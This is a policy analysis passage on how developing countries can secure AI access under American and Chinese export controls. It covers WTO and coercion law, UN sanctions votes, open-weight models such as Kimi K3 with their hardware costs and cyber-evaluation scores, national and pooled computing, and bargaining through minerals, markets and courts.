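American officials have long argued that only the country taking the action can judge whether the national security exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a case that Ukraine brought over Russian limits on transit. The panel held that it could review whether an emergency existed and whether the measures were plausibly connected to it. It found that both conditions were met and accepted Russia's defence. In 2022 other panels ruled against the United States over steel and aluminium tariffs and over labels on goods from Hong Kong, because they found no emergency serious enough. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so the rulings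 have no legal force.

Kumar notes that no panel has yet applied these rules to AI chips. China filed a complaint about the American chip controls in December 2022, but it has not led to a ruling. The United States can reasonably argue that the words "directly or indirectly" cover chips that might reach the Chinese military. That argument is weaker for chips sold to Brazil, where BIS has presented no evidence of diversion. But even if Brazil won a case, the United States could appeal and leave it unresolved.

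A customer who loses access to an online model has even weaker legal grounds for complaint. The WTO's agreement on services mainly protects companies that sell abroad, not their foreign customers, so it would do little for a Kenyan bank whose American supplier had cut it off.

### When economic pressure becomes unlawful

Customary international law forbids states from coercing one another over matters that each may decide for itself, such as its economic system and foreign policy. A 1970 UN General Assembly declaration applies this rule to economic measures that aim to make another state subordinate its sovereign rights. Developing countries often cite the declaration. Western governments tend to read the rule more narrowly, and courts have given that reading some support.

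The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent, stopped aid to the country and imposed a trade embargo. The court ruled that American support for armed rebels was unlawful intervention, but it did not consider the economic measures to be so. It observed that a state need not continue trading with another unless a treaty requires it to. However, it found that the embargo violated a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries.

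Refusing a chip licence is probably lawful under this rule. Threatening to block Brazilian imports unless Brazil enforces American chip rules on its own territory comes closer to coercion, because it uses unrelated trade to change how Brazil's government uses its authority. No court has drawn the line between the two. Secondary sanctions raise the separate question of whether a state may punish foreigners for dealings that took place entirely abroad. Some rich American allies also object to these sanctions. Ireland, speaking for the European Union in October 2026, disagreed with how American sanctions on Cuba reach into other countries, according to UA.News' *UN General Assembly calls on US to lift Cuba embargo* (2026).

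Treaties give countries a stronger legal basis for objecting than customary international law does, but a state can withdraw from them. In 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to allow exports of medicine, food and aircraft safety parts to Iran under a 1955 treaty. The US government announced the same day that it was ending the treaty.

### How countries voted at the United Nations

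General Assembly resolutions on sanctions are recommendations. They do not bind the United States, but they show which governments will object in public.

| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2025 | An international day against unilateral coercive measures | 116 | 51 | 6 |
| 29 October 2025 | US embargo on Cuba | 165 | 7 | 12 |
| 24 November 2025 | Economic coercion of developing countries (committee vote) | 123 | 15 | 39 |
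| 28 October 2026 | US embargo on Cuba | 130 | 17 | 25 |

The November 2025 text is the most relevant to AI access because it concerns economic pressure on developing countries in general. The Assembly normally takes it up every two years. Iraq introduced it for the Group of 77 (G77), the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, now with well over a hundred members. India, South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Mexico and Vietnam voted in favour, along with the five countries on the American chip list. The United Arab Emirates also voted in favour, eight months before BIS moved it into the group of close American allies. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Israel and Ukraine were among those that voted against it. Most European Union members abstained, as did Japan and South Korea. Argentina and Paraguay, both G77 members, voted against it, and Bolivia abstained.

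The vote to create an international day against unilateral coercive measures split rich countries from poor ones more sharply. The UAE, Türkiye and Panama were among the six abstainers, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures*. The day's sponsor said in a United Nations debate that its purpose was "symbolic, yet very powerful".

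Support for Cuba at the United Nations has fallen fast. In 2024, 187 countries voted against the embargo and only the United States and Israel voted to keep it, UN records show. In October 2026, 130 countries voted against it, the fewest since 1995. Colombia, Ecuador and Costa Rica voted with the United States, and Peru, Chile and Honduras abstained, as Diario Correo's *ONU vuelve a rechazar el embargo a Cuba* reports.

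Cuba blames American pressure for its weakest backing in 30 years in the UN vote against the embargo. Its foreign minister accused Washington of threatening governments with tariffs, visa bans and support for their domestic opponents, according to *U.N. votes to end blockade against Cuba over U.S. opposition* (2026) in Workers World, an American communist newspaper. Chile and Peru said they abstained because of the human rights situation in Cuba. The Straits Times' *Cuba wins UN vote against US embargo with weakest backing in 30 years* (2026) reports that the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, denied there was a blockade, arguing that no ring of warships surrounds the island. Pressure and conviction probably both changed some votes, but the vote count doesn't show how many votes each changed. If Cuba is right about the threats, governments that object to coercion in principle may stop objecting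 when they are threatened themselves.

### Different priorities on AI

The G77 vote makes developing countries look more united than they are. Of the ten BRICS members at the Rio summit, China, Russia, Egypt, Ethiopia and Iran joined the October 2026 statement against coercive measures. Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the UAE are not among the signatories listed in Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Thirteen of the 28 signatories were on the American arms-embargo list as of 2025. Those thirteen have long been denied chips, while India and Brazil still have access they could lose.

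India has supported wider access to AI for all countries while seeking closer ties with the United States, the main supplier. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where more than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration on spreading the benefits of AI. An American delegate told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. India joined the American-led Pax Silica the same week. Its two aims are compatible, but pursuing both makes India an unlikely leader of a campaign against American controls.

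African governments have concentrated on money and skills. The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy calls for a common regional approach, and a declaration in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa. CSIS reports that the fund aims to create 500,000 jobs a year, but it would need large contributions from rich countries and private donors. The African Group takes a firmer position on coercion. Namibia's ambassador, speaking for the group in October 2026, called for an end to the embargo on Cuba and cited the Cuban doctors who worked in West Africa during the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

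Other governments accept controls or at least help to enforce them. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. It also voted for the G77 text that November. These actions are compatible if Singapore objects to coercion but also wants to protect its reputation as a trading hub.

At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, the main division was over safety and capacity-building, which means training people and providing the equipment to use and regulate AI. Representatives of 170 countries took part (Donmez, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, 2026). Of the groups that sent written submissions beforehand, only governments put capacity-building first, and most of the others put safety first (IT-Online, *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*, 2026). The summary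 doesn't separate developing countries from other governments, so it doesn't show that developing countries care little about safety.

Some people in developing countries want stricter AI rules and think capacity-building is how to get them. *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026), written from Asia, points out that a regulator who cannot evaluate a frontier model cannot regulate it, and that the region has barely begun to discuss catastrophic risks. Kenya and Singapore were founding members of an international network of government AI safety institutes in 2024. Countries like these can object to an American or Chinese veto over AI and still want limits on it. They would need access to advanced models to test them, and a vote on the limits that followed.

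## What countries do to depend less on one supplier

A government that distrusts its AI supplier can keep copies of open models, buy chips from a rival supplier, build its own data centre, share one with its neighbours or bargain for better terms. None of these protects all four layers of access. The costs and times below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Option | Cost | Time | Protects against | Still depends on |
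|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models run at home | About $1 million of hardware for the largest | Weeks, if the chips are already in the country | Withdrawal of an online model | Foreign chips, and developers who keep publishing |
| Chinese AI chips | Hard to establish, as few are on offer | Uncertain | American chip licences | China, with a risk of American penalties |
| National data centres | Hundreds of millions of dollars | One to four years | A foreign cloud operator ending its service | Foreign chips and often foreign partners |
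| A regional pool | Similar, but shared | About four years | A foreign cloud operator ending its service | Foreign chips and the host country |
| Guarantees and counter-pressure | Whatever the country trades away | Months to years | Sudden or unexplained restrictions | The supplier keeping its word |

### Open-weight models as insurance

A downloaded open-weight model runs without an account, a key or a connection to its developer, so the developer cannot switch it off. This makes it good protection against a shutdown like that of June 2026. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, treats this lack of control as a danger, because users can remove the safeguards and pass copies on.

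The most capable open-weight model of mid-2026 was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 terabytes. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second that takes

$$\frac{1.56 \times 10^{12} \times 8}{10^{8}} \approx 125{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 35 \text{ hours}$$

and the result fits on one ordinary disk. A ministry could do this over a weekend.

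However, the copy does not improve. It has no information about events or software flaws that appeared after its training, and the developer may not release the weights of the next version. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without weights in the autumn of 2026.

Using an open model through another company's servers gives much weaker protection than running it on one's own. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires larger companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that if the United States put Moonshot on a sanctions list, such an agreement would plainly count as doing business with a listed company. An American host would then have to drop the model, and its customers in Lagos or Dhaka would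 lose access.

Woodward and Rogoyski recount that an association of start-ups and a coalition that included Microsoft and Nvidia protested in July 2026 after reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models. A country that already had the weights and its own servers could have kept running the models whatever the outcome.

### How far Kimi K3 trails the closed models

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly ran two tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability. They published the results in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) on 23 July 2026, days before Moonshot released the model's weights.

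ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The path through them has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

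| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 flaws | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The American ExploitBench score comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking before K3, scored 24 per cent and reached step 11, so open models were improving quickly but remained well behind.

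The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to find their maximum ability. Ordinary customers could use those models only with the safeguards on, so the gap between K3 and what a foreign bank could buy was smaller than the table suggests. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the institutes call the evaluation preliminary.

The tests cover only hacking. On general work, K3 is much closer to the leaders, according to Moonshot's own figures. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, reports 93.5 per cent for K3 and 92.6 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5 on a test of graduate-level science, but 43.5 and 53.3 per cent respectively on a harder exam taken without tools. A developer's choice of benchmarks deserves some suspicion, although Moonshot does concede a "noticeable gap in user experience". K3 looks adequate as a backup for a tax office or a school system, but a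 bank's security team would lose much more by switching to it.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. A bank without such access gets little of that time and depends on its software suppliers to use it to fix their products.

### The hardware for 2.8 trillion parameters

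K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. A chip must have the weights in its memory to use them quickly, so the precision at which the developer stores each number largely decides how many chips the model needs. Moonshot stores most of them in a 4-bit format, or half a byte each:

$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5 \text{ bytes} = 1.4 \text{ terabytes}$$

The actual file is about 160 gigabytes larger, because the format adds a scaling factor for each block of numbers and some parts of the model use higher precision. At 16 bits per parameter the model would take 5.6 terabytes, four times the 4-bit estimate.

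The chips also need room for the text they are working on. These are set-ups that people have run or that developers of serving software support:

| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Chips | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 32 | 2,560 GB |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 2,256 GB |
| B200 | 192 GB | 16 | 3,072 GB |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 | 2,304 GB |

The B300 and B200 figures come from *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Their set-up guide, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists two H200 servers as a tested configuration. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran the model on 32 H100s. Another cloud company, Spheron, calculated that eight B200s have about 25 gigabytes less memory than the model needs.

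K3 needs a minimum of roughly eight chips to hold the model, so one server is enough to run it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (2026) recommends 64 or more chips to serve it efficiently.

Renting eight B300s for a year would cost about $160,000 to $210,000 at the prices SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* derives from its cost model. Spheron was charging $53.92 an hour for eight in November 2026, or about $470,000 a year. But a government that wants protection should own its machines, since a foreign owner can end a lease. Thirty-two H100s would cost about $1 million at 2025 prices. They draw about 40 kilowatts, or perhaps 52 with cooling, so a generator could run them during a blackout on about 340 litres of diesel a day.

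A university in Brazil or Malaysia would still need an American licence to buy even one such server. A university in Kenya would not, which gives it a reason to buy soon in case the rules change. Smaller models need much less hardware. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes when stored at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a single H100.

### China's own power to withhold

A country that switches to Chinese models replaces one supplier state with another. In July 2026 Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

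On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. China would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17 (Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026). The proposed bans include tools for attacking critical infrastructure and large models trained on what Chinese law calls core data (Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026).

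Lawyers and journalists differ over which models would need a licence under China's draft export rules. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says the rules target models trained on "important data" that also have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats important data as a separate ground. On its reading, a model's core technology would also need a licence if the model took 10²⁶ operations to train, had 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's leaders. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Harsh Shivam, 2026) gives a similar account. The law firm's reading is probably more reliable because it works through the draft item by item. Under that reading, the rules would cover any successor to K3 of the same size,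 whatever data it was trained on.

Whether a foreign user would notice depends on how the model reaches them:

- Online access through an app, website or API would stay outside the controls.
- Technology already in the public domain, including published weights, would also stay outside.
- New open-source releases could get an automatic licence.
- A Chinese company could get an automatic licence to install a model in its own data centre abroad.
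- Installing a covered model on a foreign customer's hardware would count as an export and need an ordinary licence.

These rules would give foreign customers the most freedom to use Chinese AI in the form that is easiest to cut off. A Nigerian bank could subscribe to a model hosted in Shanghai without any paperwork, but might need Beijing's approval to run an unpublished model in Lagos, where nobody could cut it off.

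The proposal was still a draft in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Since 16 October, a temporary rule has required exports of the listed technologies to be registered, including the licensing of model weights for use abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is leaving the supply open while making clear that it can close it. That seems right, and the registrations support it.

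China had already used this kind of power over minerals. In April 2025, during its tariff dispute with Washington, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. India was not a party to the dispute, but its carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks. In October 2025 China announced wider controls, under which it would review case by case exports of rare earths for making advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. It suspended those controls until 10 November 2026 but left the April licences in place. As that date approached, it extended its export controls in other areas. Besides the AI proposal, Akin lists new or revised controls on drones, tunnel-boring machines and dredgers, in force since 18 November.

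### Chinese chips, and what buyers chose

Buying Chinese chips is the only option on the list that could free a country from American chip licences. The leading ones are Huawei's Ascend series. On paper, the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, had about four-fifths of the computing power of Nvidia's H100 at 16 bits. Huawei made up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system had around 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip rack, but needed more than five times as many chips and about four times the electricity, which is a serious drawback where power is scarce.

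Supply is a bigger obstacle. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, nearly all for Chinese customers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will be under 4 per cent of Nvidia's by computing power, which would leave little to export.

The United States has also tried to deter foreigners from using Huawei's Ascend chips. On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that using them "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls, but it soon softened the announcement to a warning about the risks. In the guidance itself, BIS named three models, the 910B, 910C and 910D, and said Huawei had probably obtained them in breach of American rules, because designing or making them involved American technology. Under those rules, knowingly buying or using goods obtained through a violation can itself be a violation. China replied that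 companies which helped to enforce the guidance might break Chinese law, so a data centre in Jakarta could face penalties whether it used the chips or refused them.

On 19 May Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would be the first to deploy Huawei's Ascend servers at national scale, with 3,000 chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later without explanation, and the trade ministry said the government had no part in the project. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. In July Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering a few thousand older chips to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not yet closed a deal.

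There is little sign so far that denying countries chips makes them turn to China, as opponents of American controls commonly argue. The Emirati company G42 gave up Huawei equipment to get Nvidia's processors, and Malaysia promised to comply after BIS listed it. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the CNAS index, report that about 70 per cent of national AI projects have a foreign partner and that four-fifths of those partners are American.

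The claim is more convincing for models. DeepSeek's large estimated share in Cuba, Iran and Syria is consistent with it but does not prove it. Switching models costs a user almost nothing, whereas changing chips means buying new machines and rewriting software. American controls may even have helped create this alternative. A commentator quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* says that Chinese developers lack the chips to serve every user themselves, so they gain influence by letting others run their models. He adds that the shortage only partly explains this.

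Huawei had few chips to sell, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security was threatening anyone who used them, so the lack of Chinese chip sales doesn't prove that buyers prefer American chips. If Huawei one day had a million spare chips, a buyer that the US government had kept waiting for a year could choose Huawei instead.

### National and shared computing

A country can also put chips on its own soil and keep control of who uses them. Three programmes show how differently governments and companies go about it:

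| Programme | Chips | Cost | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 in 2025, mostly Nvidia | About $540 million budgeted for computing | Private data centre companies |
| Cassava Technologies, in five African countries | 12,000 Nvidia chips planned over three to four years | Up to $720 million | Cassava, a private African company |
| LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland | About 11,900 from the American company AMD | About €200 million, including running costs | EuroHPC, a joint European body |

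The costs are not directly comparable. India's budget is about $14,000 per chip because the state mainly subsidises users, who rent time from companies that bought the hardware. Cassava's is $60,000 because it has to pay for everything. LUMI's chips are older.

India's cabinet approved the mission in March 2024, and within only about 14 months companies had offered more than 34,000 chips. But the government cannot simply seize a private company's machines in a crisis, and those companies have their own contracts with American suppliers. Cassava began in South Africa and planned to expand to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. African researchers would then rent from an African company instead of a foreign cloud operator, but they would still depend on a commercial supplier.

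The LUMI supercomputer comes closest to a true pool. Around ten European countries paid for half of it and divide half of the computing time according to what each contributed. EuroHPC paid for the other half and allocates the remaining time to users across Europe. LUMI took about four years to go from agreement to full operation, and its members were rich neighbours with a common legal system. An African or South-East Asian version would have to settle which country hosts the machine, since the host could turn it off. Choosing a host that needs no American licence would help. If Malaysia hosted the pool, every member's access would be exposed to Malaysia's dealings with the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

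All three run on American-designed chips, so they protect a country against losing rented computing but not against losing future chip shipments. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the CNAS index's conclusion that countries building national data centres to escape American cloud platforms mostly end up depending on another layer of American technology. That is true, although chips take longer to cut off than cloud services.

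### The layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski asked in an August 2026 paper whether a country with little AI of its own could keep up with the leaders. They concluded that it could not keep up in training frontier models. The cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and single runs should pass a billion dollars by 2027. A latecomer also needs gigawatts of power and researchers it cannot hire.

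Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given AI ability about every eight months, so after two years it takes about an eighth as much. A determined state can therefore build a model that matches the leading models of some time ago, though by then it could usually download one as good.

They recommend several protections together:

1. Negotiate guarantees of access with supplier states, including published criteria and advance consultation.
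2. Build enough computing at home to run models for government and critical services.
3. Keep open-weight models as a fallback.
4. Pool larger facilities with other countries.
5. Train people who can test, adapt and operate the systems, and persuade them to stay.
6. Maintain basic cyber security, because most attacks still exploit old weaknesses.

Users should have two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, plus an open-weight model on local servers, and should regularly practise switching between them. This practice is easy to neglect, but an application written for one model often behaves badly with another, and a hospital should discover such problems before it loses access to the model it relies on.

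Woodward and Rogoyski roughly estimate that the domestic computing would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language would cost single-digit millions, and independent testing would cost tens of millions a year. An outlay of $100 million is about 0.07 per cent of Kenya's annual economic output but closer to 1 per cent for a country the size of Togo, which makes pooling with other countries much more attractive there.

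The strategy's first layer, its guarantees, is the weakest for non-aligned states. Woodward and Rogoyski's list includes exemptions for allies, but Kenya and Brazil are not allies in that sense, so they would have to offer something in return or threaten to take something away.

### Minerals, markets and courts

Brazil has the world's second-largest known reserves of rare earths, over a fifth of the total. In August 2025 its finance minister, Fernando Haddad, said that they could be part of talks with Washington over American tariffs. Brazil could similarly offer them in exchange for chip licences, since the United States wants sources outside China.

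Brazil mined well under 1 per cent of the world's rare earths in 2024, and China does about 90 per cent of the refining, so Brazil cannot yet threaten to withhold supply. It can offer future supply, and might get a standing arrangement on licences in return if the United States helped to finance the mines. Brazil's bargaining power would shrink once American companies owned the mines.

The Democratic Republic of Congo has more immediate bargaining power, because it produces around three-quarters of the world's cobalt, a metal used in batteries. It suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, and prices more than doubled. In December 2025 it signed a partnership giving the United States preferential access to minerals in return for investment and security cooperation. The agreement did not include AI chips, and a poor country with only one strong source of bargaining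 power may have more urgent uses for it.

Countries with large markets can threaten suppliers' sales. A Brazilian law of April 2025 lets the government suspend trade concessions and intellectual property obligations towards countries that take unilateral measures against Brazil. Using the law against American cloud companies would hurt them, but it would first hurt the Brazilian firms that rely on their services. The threat is more useful for getting those companies to lobby the US government, as they did against the AI Diffusion Rule. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that AI developers are reluctant to withdraw because foreign customers provide a growing share of their revenue, but that the June directive overrode that reluctance.

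Courts are quicker and cheaper than trade retaliation. Microsoft restored Nayara Energy's services just before a hearing in Delhi, and in 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X until it obeyed the court's orders. Both companies could comply without defying a direct order from their own government. Lawsuits therefore work well against over-compliance, when a supplier restricts service more than its home government requires. They would have been nearly useless against the June directive, because if a judge in Mumbai had ordered Anthropic to restore its models, the company would have risked prosecution in the United States by obeying.
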